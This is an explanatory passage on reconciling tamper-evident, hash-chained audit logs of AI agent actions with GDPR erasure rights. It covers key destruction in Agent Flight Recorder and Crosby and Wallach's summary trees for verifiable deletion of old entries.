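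Data-protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum, and people can sometimes have their data erased under it. But deleting an entry breaks a hash chain, so systems usually keep the contents outside the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* recommends keeping sensitive material off the blockchain. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the contents of each event and chain only their hash and a few details, such as the tool's name and the time. Auditors then get keys only to the events they need.

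The operator can then erase an event by destroying its key, but the recorder derives that key from a key for the whole batch, so the operator has to destroy or replace the batch key too. According to the published formulas, anyone with the system's master secret can recompute the batch key, so the operator would also have to destroy that secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this kind of erasure satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The remaining details might still identify somebody. A fingerprint of something short and predictable, such as a phone number, can also reveal the original, because an attacker can compute the fingerprints of all possible numbers and look for a match.

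For routine deletion, Crosby and Wallach have a neater method. Each branch of their tree can carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the date of the newest one, and auditors check these summaries along with the fingerprints. The owner can then delete a whole branch and keep only its top fingerprint and summary. If the newest date in the summary is more than six months old, an auditor can verify that the owner deleted only old entries, and not the record of last week's incident.
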